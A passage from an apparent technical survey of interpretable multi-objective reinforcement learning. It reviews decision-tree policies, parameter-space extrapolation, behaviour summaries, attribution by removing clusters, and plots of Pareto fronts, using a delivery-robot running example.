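- Otherwise, if traffic on the main road is heavy, take the lane.
- Otherwise, take the main road.

Trees are difficult to train by the usual methods, which improve a policy through many tiny adjustments. Moving the threshold from 30% to 30.1% usually changes no action, so the algorithm gets no signal about which way to move it. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, describe two common ways around this. One is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, which makes the tree a surrogate policy. The other is to train a "soft" tree and convert it to an ordinary one at the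 end. Each test in a soft tree blends several facts and sends the situation partly down both branches. Either way, the tree that people read can behave differently from the policy that was trained. Some designers reduce the difference by making the fitted tree larger, but larger trees are harder to read. The well-known VIPER method learns trees with 1,000 nodes (tests and actions together), which few people could read.

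Their own method, SYMPOL, keeps an ordinary tree throughout training:

1. Start with a full tree of a chosen depth. Each test has a score for every fact it could examine and a threshold for each.
2. To act, use the fact with the highest score at each test. Subtract the threshold from the observed value, convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1 with a smooth S-shaped function, and round it to 0 or 1 to select a branch.
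3. To learn, use PPO in the normal way, but calculate the adjustments as if the rounding and the selection of the highest score had not happened.
4. After training, remove branches that no situation can reach.

With a charge of 28% and a threshold of 30%, the difference is −2 and the smooth function gives 0.12. The robot rounds this to 0 and treats the charge as low. The slope of the smooth function there is about 0.1, which gives PPO a direction to move the threshold, even though a tiny move wouldn't change which branch the robot takes.

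Marton and colleagues use PPO to train policies that are trees. The critic is a neural network, but PPO needs it only during training, so the policy stays readable. They report that the trees averaged 50 nodes and beat other tree-based methods. In most of their test environments, the trees performed about as well as neural networks.

A tree with 50 nodes has about 25 tests and 25 possible outcomes. To check one turn, the owner follows a single path, which might involve five tests. To know how the robot would behave in general, she has to understand the whole tree. A tree is also only as clear as the variables it tests. An owner can understand tests on charge and traffic, but may not understand one on the angular velocity of the third joint of a robot leg.

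SYMPOL trains on a single reward. A designer with several objectives could combine them using fixed weights, train one tree for each set of weights, and compare the trees. But separately trained trees could differ in many places for reasons unrelated to the objectives, such as randomness in training.

Another possibility is to make the preference weight one of the facts that the tree can test. The robot's tree might then become:

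- If the charge is below 30%, take the flat road.
- Otherwise, if the speed weight is above 0.4, take the main road.
- Otherwise, take the lane.

The owner could read from this tree that her preference stops mattering when the battery is low, and that moving the slider from 0.5 to 0.9 does nothing. Neither fact is visible in the parameters of a preference-conditioned network. However, the tree can only change its behaviour at a threshold, so responding more smoothly to the slider would require more tests and make the tree harder to read. The experiments with SYMPOL don't show how well a tree would perform at this harder task.

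Even a perfect tree doesn't show how much the detour along the flat road reduces speed over a whole run, so the owner would still need to compare vector returns.

### A map from parameters to outcomes

Xia, Wang and Herrmann (2026), in *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep the neural network and look for directions in which its parameters can move to trade one objective for another. Their method, LLE-MORL, has five steps:

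1. Train several base policies with PPO, each under different preference weights.
2. Continue training each base policy briefly under slightly different weights, and record how its parameters changed.
3. Create new policies without training by adding multiples of that change to the base policy's parameters.
4. Measure the vector returns of the new policies and discard the dominated ones.
5. Train the remaining policies briefly under matching weights. Keep the policies that no other dominates, from before and after this last round.

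Each new policy has the parameters θ + αΔθ, where θ is the list of the base policy's parameters, Δθ is the recorded change, and α is the chosen multiple. Setting α to 0 gives the base policy, and setting it to 1 gives the briefly retrained one. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two, and values outside that range extrapolate.

Suppose a robot's policy had only two parameters, a throttle setting of 0.6 and a braking setting of 0.3, after training with a speed weight of 0.6. Brief retraining with a speed weight of 0.5 changes them to 0.5 and 0.35, so Δθ is (−0.1, +0.05). The designer can then make new policies without further training by adding αΔθ to the original settings. An α of 1.5 gives a more economical policy, with settings of 0.45 and 0.375 and a matching speed weight of 0.45. An α of −1 gives a faster one, with settings of 0.7 and 0.25 and a matching speed weight of 0.7.

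Each base policy has one direction with two objectives and two directions with three. Xia and colleagues tried values of α from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.05, which gives 61 new policies per base policy with two objectives and 61 × 61 = 3,721 with three.

The dial α is the readable part of this system. A designer can label it with measured outcomes, so that users see how much speed they lose and how much energy they save at each position. The individual parameters and the way the network drives remain as hard to interpret as in any other network. The throttle and braking settings in the example above are easy to understand because they are invented, but in a real network Δθ is a list of small changes to thousands of numbers that mean nothing by themselves.

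### Why the map only works nearby

Xia and colleagues base the method on what they call the parameter-performance relationship. As they define it, this relationship holds if some function h gives the change in returns for every small change in the parameters:

V(θ + Δθ) − V(θ) = h(θ, Δθ)

This condition excludes nothing, because one can always define h as the difference on the left. The useful assumption is that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the returns. They prove that this holds if the rewards are bounded, the returns vary smoothly with the parameters, and the probabilities of actions don't respond too sharply to them. The proof bounds the change in returns by a constant times the change in parameters, and the constant contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². Their experiments use a discount factor γ of 0.995, which makes this factor 40,000, so the guarantee is very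 loose.

They also prove a limit on how far a new policy's returns can be from the true Pareto front. With two objectives, the limit has the form:

error ≤ C × (|α| + α²)

The constant C is larger if the parameters of the best policies follow a more sharply curved path, if returns are more sensitive to the parameters, or if the brief retraining moved the policy further. Increasing α from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the limit fivefold, from 0.75C to 3.75C. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, not an estimate of it. For example, the limit is 2C at an α of 1, although the policy there is the retrained one, which is exactly on the front under the proof's assumptions.

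The proof requires the base policies and the retrained policies to be truly Pareto-optimal, the front to consist of smooth pieces, and nearby points on a piece to correspond one to one with nearby parameters. PPO guarantees none of these conditions. Xia and colleagues' own examples include a base policy that turned out to be dominated and a case in which brief retraining moved the policy to a different piece of the front.

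The experiments do support a local connection. Xia and colleagues trained policies for a simulated swimming robot and compared their parameters. Because the order of units in a neural network is arbitrary, they first matched the units of two networks to make the networks as similar as possible. A briefly retrained policy had parameters close to those of its base policy but noticeably different returns. A policy trained from scratch under the new weights had returns similar to the retrained policy's but very different parameters. Two policies can therefore make the same trade-off in unrelated ways, and the dial for one base policy can't be used to interpret another. The parameters also differ between training runs, so a designer has to relabel the dials each time.

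The method may find some policies that weighted sums miss. If a smooth change in parameters led from Fast to Steady, extrapolation from Fast could reach Steady. The last step would then keep Steady, even if further training moved a copy of it back towards Fast. But the base policies come from weighted sums, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the method might never reach a separate part of the front that no weights select.

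### What the extrapolation achieves

Xia and colleagues compared LLE-MORL with four other algorithms on simulated robots. Of those four, MORL/D, Felten's framework that shares information between policies, had the highest hypervolume in all five tasks below. Training lasted one million steps on tasks with two objectives and two million on tasks with three.

| Task | Measure | MORL/D | LLE-MORL without step 5 | LLE-MORL |
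|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, 2 objectives | Hypervolume | 70,500 | 77,400 | 78,200 |
| | Expected utility | 11.3 | 10.3 | 11.6 |
| Hopper, 2 objectives | Hypervolume | 375,000 | 476,000 | 487,000 |
| | Expected utility | 498 | 567 | 574 |
| Ant, 2 objectives | Hypervolume | 184,000 | 258,000 | 268,000 |
| | Expected utility | 309 | 381 | 393 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | Hypervolume | 90.1 million | 102.0 million | 106.3 million |
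| | Expected utility | 382 | 358 | 369 |
| Ant, 3 objectives | Hypervolume | 26.9 million | 33.8 million | 36.1 million |
| | Expected utility | 198 | 189 | 196 |

On the two-objective Hopper, LLE-MORL had a 30% higher hypervolume than MORL/D, and only about a tenth of that gain came from the final round of training. Xia and colleagues write that LLE-MORL kept a significant advantage in both hypervolume and expected utility with three objectives, but MORL/D had slightly higher expected utility on both three-objective tasks. These differences are smaller than the reported uncertainty, so the results are best read as a tie on expected utility and a lead for LLE-MORL on hypervolume.

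The dial's contribution to this success is less clear. In a test without step 5, Xia and colleagues varied the spacing of α. Increasing the number of values from five (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) to 201 over the same range raised the hypervolume on the two-objective Hopper from 480,000 to 495,000, a gain of 3%. The gain was 15% on Ant and under 1% on Swimmer. The base policies, the retrained policies and a few points around them therefore seem to account for most of the lead over MORL/D on Hopper. The finer spacing mainly fills in the gaps between them, which could still matter to a user who wants small adjustments.

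The comparison may also make the method look better than it is. Its new policies need no training, but measuring their returns requires running each one, and the stated budget appears to cover only the training phases. Six base policies with 61 variants each make up to 366 candidates. Testing each candidate once for 500 steps would take up to 183,000 steps, more than the whole training budget of 150,000 steps in a shorter version of the experiment.

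The measurements show that moving along these directions produces good policies, but none of the measurements concerns interpretability. Xia and colleagues expect that a structured set of policies would make it easier to select one, but they state that selection was not their main focus. They did not test whether users could predict the effect of moving along a direction, or whether users would choose better this way than from an ordinary list of policies.

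### Mixing the parameters of language models

In *Rewarded Soups* (2023), Ramé and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to language models by fine-tuning them on different rewards and interpolating between their parameters. If one model were trained for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, a mixing weight of 0.7 would set each parameter to 70% of its value in the helpful model plus 30% of its value in the harmless one.

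Rewarded soups get their directions from the specialists they mix, so the designer needs a trained model for each reward, and the mixture stays between those models. LLE-MORL instead finds a direction by training briefly with changed objective weights, and it can continue past both of the policies that define that direction.

In both cases, the mixing number is easy to read, but its effect on the outcomes has to be measured, because averaging two policies' parameters need not average their returns. If Fast and Frugal came from separate training runs, one network might use its first unit to track the battery and its second to track traffic, while the other did the reverse. Averaging the parameters would blur both signals, and the resulting robot might drive worse than either specialist. Starting both specialists from the same trained model makes this less likely, because their units begin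 with the same roles.

### A table of relations between objectives

Another readable structure is a small table of how the objectives affect one another. In *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation*, Zhan and Cao (2019) train an agent together with an "inter-objective relationship matrix". It has a row and a column for each objective, and they describe the entry in row i and column j as the impact of objective j on objective i. The agent multiplies the matrix by its list of predicted values, V, to get a new list that it uses in training:

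Y = WV

If the row for speed were (0.7, 0.3) and the predicted values were 10 for speed and 1 for saved energy, the training value for speed would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3. For each objective in turn, the agent recalculates the row and updates its policy with the result.

The rows are hard to read as impacts because of how they are calculated. The algorithm looks for the preference weights at which the known set of policies could improve most and uses those weights as the row. GPI-LS followed the same idea when it trained at equal weights after finding Fast and Frugal. For the delivery robot, the rule would give a row of (0.5, 0.5). These entries describe where the algorithm would train next. They don't mean that saving energy contributes half of the robot's speed, since the two objectives conflict. Comparing the returns of Fast and Frugal would tell the owner more about how the objectives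 affect each other.

Zhan and Cao tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot with rewards for moving forward and staying upright, and penalties for effort and for hard contact with the ground. They compared it with policies trained on one reward alone:

| Reward | Trained on forward movement | Trained on staying upright | Trained with the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward movement | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
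| Staying upright | 76.3 | 77.4 | 92.5 |
| Effort | −4.0 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Contact | −3.4 | −3.6 | −4.0 |

The agent with the matrix did better on the two rewards and worse on the two penalties, so it made a different trade-off without dominating the others. The comparison is weak because the policy trained only to move forward moved forward the least, which suggests its training had not finished or had gone wrong. Zhan and Cao don't report the values in the learned matrix, so readers can't check whether they make sense, and they didn't test the matrix on users.

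The agent also produces sentences from a template like the one Sukkerd and colleagues use for plans, and one example shows how easily such text can mislead. It presents a change in the effort reward from −5.025 to −8.236 as an improvement that the robot turned down. If the negative numbers are penalties, as they appear to be, the alternative would take more effort and so be worse on that objective too. A user who trusted the wording would wrongly think the robot had given up a saving in effort to move faster.

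## Tracing a trade-off to the behaviour that produces it

Two policies with nearly the same returns can behave very differently. Suppose the delivery robot has also learned a policy that earns (5.1, 4.9), while Steady earns (5, 5). Steady keeps the robot on the road, but the other policy sends it across the school playground at full speed and then lets it coast to save energy. An owner who sees only the returns has no reason to look more closely at either policy.

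*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) adapts Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine benchmark, by placing treasures on both sides of the starting point. Neighbouring policies on the Pareto front can then send the submarine in opposite directions. If the waters on the left belonged to a hostile country, the direction would matter a great deal, but the policies' scores on the two objectives, treasure and time, would not show which way the submarine went.

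Some researchers describe each policy's behaviour and compare the descriptions with the returns. Others remove a behaviour and measure how the returns change.

### Summarising a policy by its important moments

An owner could watch the robot all day, but most of what she saw would be uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed an algorithm that picks out short clips instead. It treats a state as important if the best and worst actions available there have very different values:

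I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the action value, and the maximum and minimum are over all actions available in state s. For example, taking the right highway exit is important because missing it causes a long delay, while a turn in a city is unimportant if the next turn leads to a similar arrival time.

The algorithm runs 50 simulations and keeps the five most important states it finds. It shows each in a 40-step clip that ends ten steps after the state. Because the most important states are often alike, Amir and Amir also made a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

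They tested the summaries by asking people to choose a Pac-Man agent to play on their behalf. Participants picked the better agent more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the start of a game, and the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV variant helped them further. Saulières counts summaries among four main ways of explaining a whole policy, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as the standard video baseline for written summaries.

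The Pac-Man agents differed in skill, so the study doesn't show whether people can tell two trade-offs apart. Septon and colleagues tested agents with different priorities and found that the clips helped less consistently than reward bars.

Amir and Amir warn that the measure is sensitive to the number of available actions. With several objectives, combining the action values before measuring the gap can also hide the moments when the agent makes a trade-off. At the junction where the main road is worth (8, 2) and the lane is worth (5, 4), the combined values at equal weights are 5 and 4.5, so the importance is only 0.5. At another turning, where one road is worth (8, 2) and the other is a dead end worth (1, 1), the importance is 5 − 1 = 4.

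A short summary would therefore show the robot's obvious choice to avoid the dead end before its choice to give up energy for speed. The junction has the larger gap in saved energy (2, compared with 1 at the dead end), so ranking the states separately for each objective would make the junction more likely to appear.

### Grouping policies by returns and by behaviour

A set of policies may be too large for anyone to watch clips of every one. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, used HIGHLIGHTS to sort a set into groups that are similar in both returns and behaviour:

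1. Run each policy and average its results to get its vector return.
2. Run each policy 50 times and find its five most important states, ignoring duplicates. Store them as the columns of a matrix, with a row for each feature of the state.
3. Measure two distances between every pair of policies. In objective space, take the straight-line distance between the vector returns. In behaviour space, subtract one matrix from the other, square the entries, add them up and take the square root.
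4. Search for good groupings with an evolutionary algorithm called PAN (Pareto-Set Analysis). It starts from random groupings, then repeatedly merges, splits and recombines groups and keeps the most promising results.

PAN scores a grouping by its silhouette index. For each policy, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The policy's silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. If a is 1 and b is 4, the silhouette is (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. The index is the average silhouette over all policies, and a value near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated.

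Each grouping has one index for returns and another for behaviour. A grouping may score well on one and poorly on the other, so PAN returns a range of groupings for the user to choose from.

Osika and colleagues compared PAN with k-medoids, a standard method that builds each group around one of its members. They ran k-medoids separately on the returns and on the behaviour, then scored each method's collection of groupings by hypervolume. The hypervolume here describes the groupings, not the policies, and can range from 0 to 4.

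| Task | PAN | k-medoids |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Reacher | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| Minecart | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.45 | 1.75 |

PAN was clearly better only on Lunar Lander. The paper's text lists Mountain Car as the fourth task and doesn't mention Lunar Lander, so it is unclear which task produced this result. PAN also had an advantage in this comparison, because it selects groupings by their hypervolume, while k-medoids never uses both spaces at once.

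The scores also limit how good any compromise can be. A grouping with silhouettes of S₁ and S₂ covers an area of (1 + S₁)(1 + S₂) by itself, which can't exceed the hypervolume of the whole collection. No grouping on Highway can therefore have had a silhouette above 0.32 in both spaces, so the compromise groups were fairly loose.

### Twelve ways to drive on a highway

Osika and colleagues examined the Highway task in detail. A simulated car earns rewards for speed, for avoiding collisions and for keeping to the right. They tried 1,000 sets of weights, and 12 policies remained after they removed the dominated ones. All 12 avoided collisions well, so the choice was between speed and keeping to the right.

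One study grouped a set of policies once by returns and once by behaviour, then measured the agreement between the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Most values were close to 0.

One explanation is that returns say little about how these policies drive. Another is that the five important states describe the driving poorly, and there are several reasons to suspect this:

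- The matrix contains states but not actions. Two policies that met the same five situations and responded in opposite ways would have a distance of 0.
- The distance compares the first column with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Two policies with the same five states in a different order would appear to behave differently.
- A state on this task describes the vehicles near the car, so part of the distance may come from the traffic that each policy happened to meet.

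The videos did reveal differences that were not visible in the returns. Three fast policies had similar returns, but only two overtook quickly and flexibly. The third stayed far behind the car in front, which Osika and colleagues think could be dangerous on a real road. Yet PAN's compromise grouping put all three in the same group. Osika and colleagues suggest showing non-technical users one representative policy from each group, so a user who saw one of the first two would not learn about the third.

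No decision maker tested the method. Osika and colleagues interpreted the videos themselves and call user studies "a critical next step". Osika's project page, *Developing Decision Support Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describes the aim as helping decision makers but reports no test with them.

### Finding neighbours that behave differently

In the 2026 study, Mone and colleagues, who include Osika, criticise the earlier method for being very sensitive to design choices and for requiring action values, which some agents don't have. Their replacement records 50 runs of each policy and uses a neural network to turn each run into three numbers. The network is trained on both states and actions to place similar runs close together. A policy's position in behaviour space is the average of these numbers over its runs.

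They then check whether policies that are neighbours in one space are also neighbours in the other. One of their measures, continuity, falls when policies have similar returns but behave differently:

continuity = 1 − 2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1)) × Σ(rank − k)

N is the number of policies and k is the number of neighbours checked for each one. The sum covers each policy's k nearest neighbours by returns that are not also among its k nearest by behaviour. "Rank" is the neighbour's place in the list of policies ordered by how close their behaviour is to that policy's.

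Suppose the robot has four policies and k is 1. Policies A and B have similar returns, as do C and D, but A and C keep to the road while B and D cross the playground. If each policy's nearest neighbour by returns is only its second nearest by behaviour, each adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the sum, for a total of 4. The sum is multiplied by 2 / (4 × 1 × 4) = 1/8, so continuity is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

A second measure, trustworthiness, swaps the two spaces and falls when policies behave alike but have different returns. Mone and colleagues used a k of 2 for both measures:

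| Task | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasures on both sides | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, treasures along one curve | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, 80 policies | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hopper, 160 policies | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On the two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, policies with similar returns mostly behaved alike. Because a high average can hide exceptions, Mone and colleagues also plotted the distance in behaviour against the distance in returns for each pair of neighbouring policies along the front. Pairs with similar returns but very different behaviour are worth examining.

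They did this with an "eyeball test", watching five runs of each policy. In one pair of Hopper policies, the first lunged forward with large movements, while the second stayed more upright and moved smoothly. They couldn't readily see a difference in the HalfCheetah pair they selected. The Hopper result is also somewhat imprecise, because an appendix table describes the lunging policy as rigid, with its body held straight.

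The averaging step can also mislead. If a policy sent the submarine left on half its runs and right on the other half, its average position would be between the two and could resemble that of a policy that went straight down. Average returns hide the coin toss between Fast and Frugal in the same way.

Mone and colleagues don't claim that the differences they find are harmful, since that depends on what the user cares about. They also didn't test the workflow with decision makers. It is still unclear how often returns are a poor guide to behaviour. The 2024 study found almost no agreement on Highway and the 2026 study found close agreement on two robots, but the studies used different tasks and descriptions of behaviour.

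### Removing a behaviour and retraining

Rajapakse and colleagues propose TREX, a method that removes one kind of behaviour at a time to try to identify which part of a policy's behaviour produces its trade-off. Comparing policies doesn't show this. TREX adapts trajectory attribution, which Deshmukh and colleagues introduced in 2023 to explain an agent's decisions using the recorded runs it had learned from.

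A whole run can include several different behaviours, so Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for attributing decisions to shorter stretches. TREX also works with short segments:

1. Choose preference weights and run the policy that needs explaining, called the expert, 25 times for up to 500 steps. Take a random action 5% of the time to add some variety.
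2. Cut the runs into segments of 20 steps, each of which overlaps the next by 5. Use the expert's own network to turn each segment into a list of numbers.
3. Group similar segments with k-means, a standard clustering method, and use the silhouette index to choose the number of clusters.
4. Train a smaller policy on all the segments to imitate the expert. This is the surrogate policy.
5. For each cluster, train another small policy on everything except that cluster, and compare its returns with the surrogate's.

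One of the tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with rewards for speed and saved energy. With equal weights, TREX found three clusters:

| Training data | Speed | Energy saved | Change in speed | Change in energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All segments (surrogate) | 1,781 | 2,129 | | |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 | +34% | −15% |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 | +24% | −6% |
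| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 | −29% | +11% |

Removing cluster 0 made the robot faster but less economical, which suggests that this cluster contains slow, economical movement. Rajapakse and colleagues watched typical segments and saw small, slow hops, as expected. In their discussion, however, they reverse the result, stating that removing cluster 0 saved energy and reduced speed, and they conclude that the cluster was responsible for speed. The table, the videos and the paper's results section support the opposite conclusion.

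Removing cluster 1 also made the robot faster, which is harder to explain because Rajapakse and colleagues describe its movements as long, fast strides, like those in cluster 2. Perhaps its strides were slower than cluster 2's, and the retrained policy could imitate cluster 2 more often once cluster 1 was gone. A rise in speed therefore doesn't prove that the removed behaviour was slow in absolute terms.

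### The attribution score

To rank the clusters, Rajapakse and colleagues first calculate the relative change in each return:

ΔR = (surrogate's return − return without the cluster) / surrogate's return

A positive value means that the return fell. For cluster 0, ΔR is (1,781 − 2,387) / 1,781 = −0.340 for speed and 0.148 for saved energy. They then combine the two changes into a reward attribution score, which is meant to be high when removing a cluster shifts the balance between the objectives:

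score = |w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|

The paper's formula has ΔR₁ in both places. This must be a misprint, because at equal weights the formula would give every cluster a score of 0. The corrected formula gives cluster 0 a score of |0.5 × (−0.340) − 0.5 × 0.148| = 0.244.

The paper reports 0.488, which is the difference without the weights. All the HalfCheetah scores leave out the weights, while the scores for the Swimmer robot and most of those for the Ant robot include them. Equal weights would halve every HalfCheetah score, so the omission doesn't change the ranking of the three clusters above, but it does affect comparisons between robots. As reported, HalfCheetah appears to have the strongest effect, with a highest score of 0.488 compared with 0.418 for Ant and 0.363 for Swimmer. With the weights included, its highest score is 0.244, the lowest of the three.

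A correctly calculated score can be high even when the trade-off isn't the main thing that changed. Rajapakse and colleagues designed the score to discount cases in which all returns fall together, because such a fall may only mean that the remaining training data is poor. Yet the Ant score of 0.418 comes from such a case. Without the cluster, the distance the robot covered fell from 913 to 778 in one direction and from 2,385 to 939 in the other. The score is high because the second fall was much larger and that objective had a weight of 0.75. To see this, a reader needs the change in each objective as well as the score.

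### How faithful the surrogate is

TREX never alters the expert. It compares one imitation with another, so its results apply to the expert only if the surrogate behaves like it. The returns show that it sometimes doesn't:

| Robot, objective and weights | Expert | Surrogate | After removing the most influential cluster for this objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed (0.5, 0.5) | 1,975 | 1,781 | 2,387 |
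| Ant, first direction (0.5, 0.5) | 2,066 | 1,713 | 1,474 |
| Swimmer, speed (0.25, 0.75) | 51.3 | 69.8 | 50.3 |

On HalfCheetah, the surrogate was 194 points slower than the expert, about a third of the effect of removing cluster 0. On Ant, the gap between the surrogate and the expert was larger than the effect of removing any cluster. On Swimmer, the policy trained without the cluster came closer to the expert's speed than the surrogate did.

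Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge these gaps but consider the imitation good enough. Out of the versions of each policy saved during training, they kept the one with the highest weighted return. This may have made the imitation worse, because that version isn't necessarily the one that imitates the expert best.

The HalfCheetah surrogate also performed poorly under its own weights. Its weighted return was (1,781 + 2,129) / 2 = 1,955, and removing either cluster 0 or cluster 1 raised this to about 2,100. Some of the apparent effect of these clusters may therefore come from a weak baseline.

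Even if the surrogate's returns were closer to the expert's, the two policies could still behave differently. A better check would be to give both policies the same situations and count how often they choose similar actions. Rajapakse and colleagues mention comparing actions, but their tables report only returns. The tables also give a single value for each policy and don't show how much it would change if the policy were retrained.

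Retraining the same policy can considerably change how its decisions are explained. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce work by Deshmukh and colleagues. They repeated the procedure in a small grid world with five random seeds, which set the random choices made in training. The cluster blamed for the most decisions accounted for an average of 50% of the agent's decisions, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points between seeds.

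Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked a basic assumption of the method, that an agent trained on all the data should predict a higher return from the starting state than one trained without a cluster of runs. This held in the grid world and in two video games, Seaquest and Breakout, but not in a third, Q\*Bert. They could not support Deshmukh and colleagues' claim that people can identify the runs responsible for a decision, because the original human study was too limited.

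### What removal and retraining can show about cause

Removing a cluster and retraining is an experiment, so it can provide evidence about causes. If a designer repeated it with many seeds and the surrogate's speed rose each time, the cluster's presence in the data would be a cause of the lower speed. As a control, the designer should also retrain with the same number of randomly chosen segments removed, because a policy can change just from having less data.

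The size of the effect depends on what replaces the missing behaviour. Suppose the expert is the earlier mixture that sprints like Fast on three street segments and coasts like Frugal on two, for a total of (6.4, 4.6). A copy retrained without examples of sprinting may coast everywhere and earn (1, 10). Speed then falls by 5.4 rather than the 6 that the sprints earned, because coasting on the same three segments earns 0.6.

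If the data also included driving at Steady's pace, the copy might drive at that pace instead of sprinting. The total would then be (3.4, 7), and speed would fall by only 3. The sprints would appear to matter a little over half as much, even though the expert's driving had not changed.

A small effect doesn't prove that a behaviour is unimportant. If two clusters both contain sprints, a copy trained without one can still learn to sprint from the other. Something like this may have happened on HalfCheetah with a speed weight of 0.75, where TREX found six clusters and removing any one of them changed neither return by more than 5%. Removing two at a time would test this explanation, but six clusters make 15 pairs, and each pair would require training another policy. Rajapakse and colleagues describe the training as computationally demanding.

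A designer could get a simpler answer by adding up the rewards in the recorded segments. The sums describe the expert itself and need no surrogate, but they don't capture any effect that one segment has on the next.

The designer could include such delayed effects without a surrogate by changing the expert's behaviour directly. Each time the robot was about to sprint, the designer could make it coast instead, then let it continue as usual, and compare the totals for the whole run. The result would still depend on the choice of coasting as the replacement, but it would apply to the policy the owner will actually use.

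## Drawing a Pareto front for a person to read

An owner can compare three policies by reading a list of their returns, but most people could not compare several hundred this way. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, expect a problem with five objectives to produce a set of about that size, although the person choosing usually wants only one solution. Their survey covers methods for supporting such choices across multi-objective optimisation, most of them developed outside reinforcement learning. A common method is to plot the solutions.

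### Two objectives

Each policy is a dot on a scatter plot, with speed on the horizontal axis and saved energy on the vertical axis. Fast is at the bottom right, Frugal is at the top left, and Steady is between them. Wasteful, at (4, 4), is below and to the left of Steady, so Steady dominates it.

The slope between two dots is the exchange rate between speed and saved energy. Moving from Frugal to Steady, the owner gains 4 units of speed and gives up 5 units of saved energy, or 5 / 4 = 1.25 units of energy per unit of speed. Moving from Steady to Fast, she gains 5 and gives up 4, a rate of 0.8. An owner who values a unit of speed as much as a unit of energy would refuse the first step and accept the second.

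If a front bulges outwards, each extra unit of speed requires giving up more of the other objective than the one before. Here the amount given up per unit of speed falls from 1.25 to 0.8 because the front dips at Steady. A fall like this is a sign that no weighted sum selects the policy in the middle.

These rates apply only to a full step from one policy to the next. The owner can't gain just one unit of speed for 1.25 units of energy, because no policy lies that close to Frugal. A line joining the dots suggests that she can, which is true only if she accepts random mixtures of policies. A staircase along the edge of the region that the policies dominate is safer, because every point on it is no better than some policy she could choose.

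The steepness of the line also depends on the scales the designer chooses for the axes. If the energy axis ran from 0 to 100, the front would look almost flat, and the step from Frugal to Steady would seem to give up very little of the saved energy, although it gives up half. Readers therefore have to work out the exchange rate from the numbers on the axes.

### Three or more objectives

Suppose the owner also wants the robot to be quiet:

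| Policy | Speed | Energy saved | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Steady | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Frugal | 1 | 10 | 6 |

The designer could show quietness by the size or colour of the dots, but such bubble charts can only show a few objectives. *Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* (2019) puts the limit at five, and that requires a three-dimensional plot.

**Scatter-plot matrices** use one scatter plot for each pair of objectives. With m objectives there are m(m − 1) / 2 pairs, so three objectives need 3 plots, five need 10 and eight need 28. Each plot is easy to read and shows the exchange rates between its two objectives. But each policy appears as a dot in every plot, so with eight objectives the reader has to find the same policy 28 times to follow it through the whole matrix.

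Dominance is also hard to see. Suppose three specialists earn (10, 10, 0), (10, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10), and a fourth policy earns (5, 5, 5). In every plot, one specialist scores 10 on both axes, so the fourth policy looks dominated. Yet no specialist dominates it overall, because each scores 0 on the remaining objective. *An Exploratory Study on Visual Exploration of Model Simulations* (2019) describes the matrix as intuitive but notes that people can't see all the dominance relations at once. Its participants worked with up to eight objectives on a large display.

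**Parallel coordinates** give each objective its own vertical axis and draw each policy as a line across all of them. With the axes in the order speed, energy, quiet, the line for Fast starts at the top, falls to the bottom and stays there. Frugal starts at the bottom, rises to the top and then drops part of the way. Steady starts in the middle and ends at the top.

Two lines that cross between neighbouring axes show a conflict, because each policy is better on one of the two objectives. All three lines cross one another between speed and energy. Between energy and quiet, only Steady and Frugal cross. If one line is above another on every axis, the higher policy dominates the lower one.

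The plot doesn't show the conflict between speed and quiet directly, because those axes aren't next to each other. The owner could work it out by counting where the lines cross between speed and quiet. Steady and Frugal cross twice, so Steady is ahead on both objectives, while Fast and Steady cross once, so each is ahead on one. Nobody could do that with hundreds of lines. One order of eight axes puts only 7 of the 28 pairs side by side, so a designer needs at least four orders to show them all.

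Changing the order of the axes can also make the same policies look more or less opposed. *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates* (2017) gives the example of two points, (15, 31, 20, 50) and (20, 5, 32, 20), whose lines cross three times. If the second and third axes are swapped, the lines cross only once.

Two other details need care:

- Every axis should have its better end at the top. If the designer plotted energy used instead of energy saved, the crossings between speed and energy would disappear, and a conflict would look like agreement.
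- The slope of a line is not an exchange rate, because it connects one policy's scores on two different scales. To find a price, the owner has to compare two policies on both axes and divide the differences.

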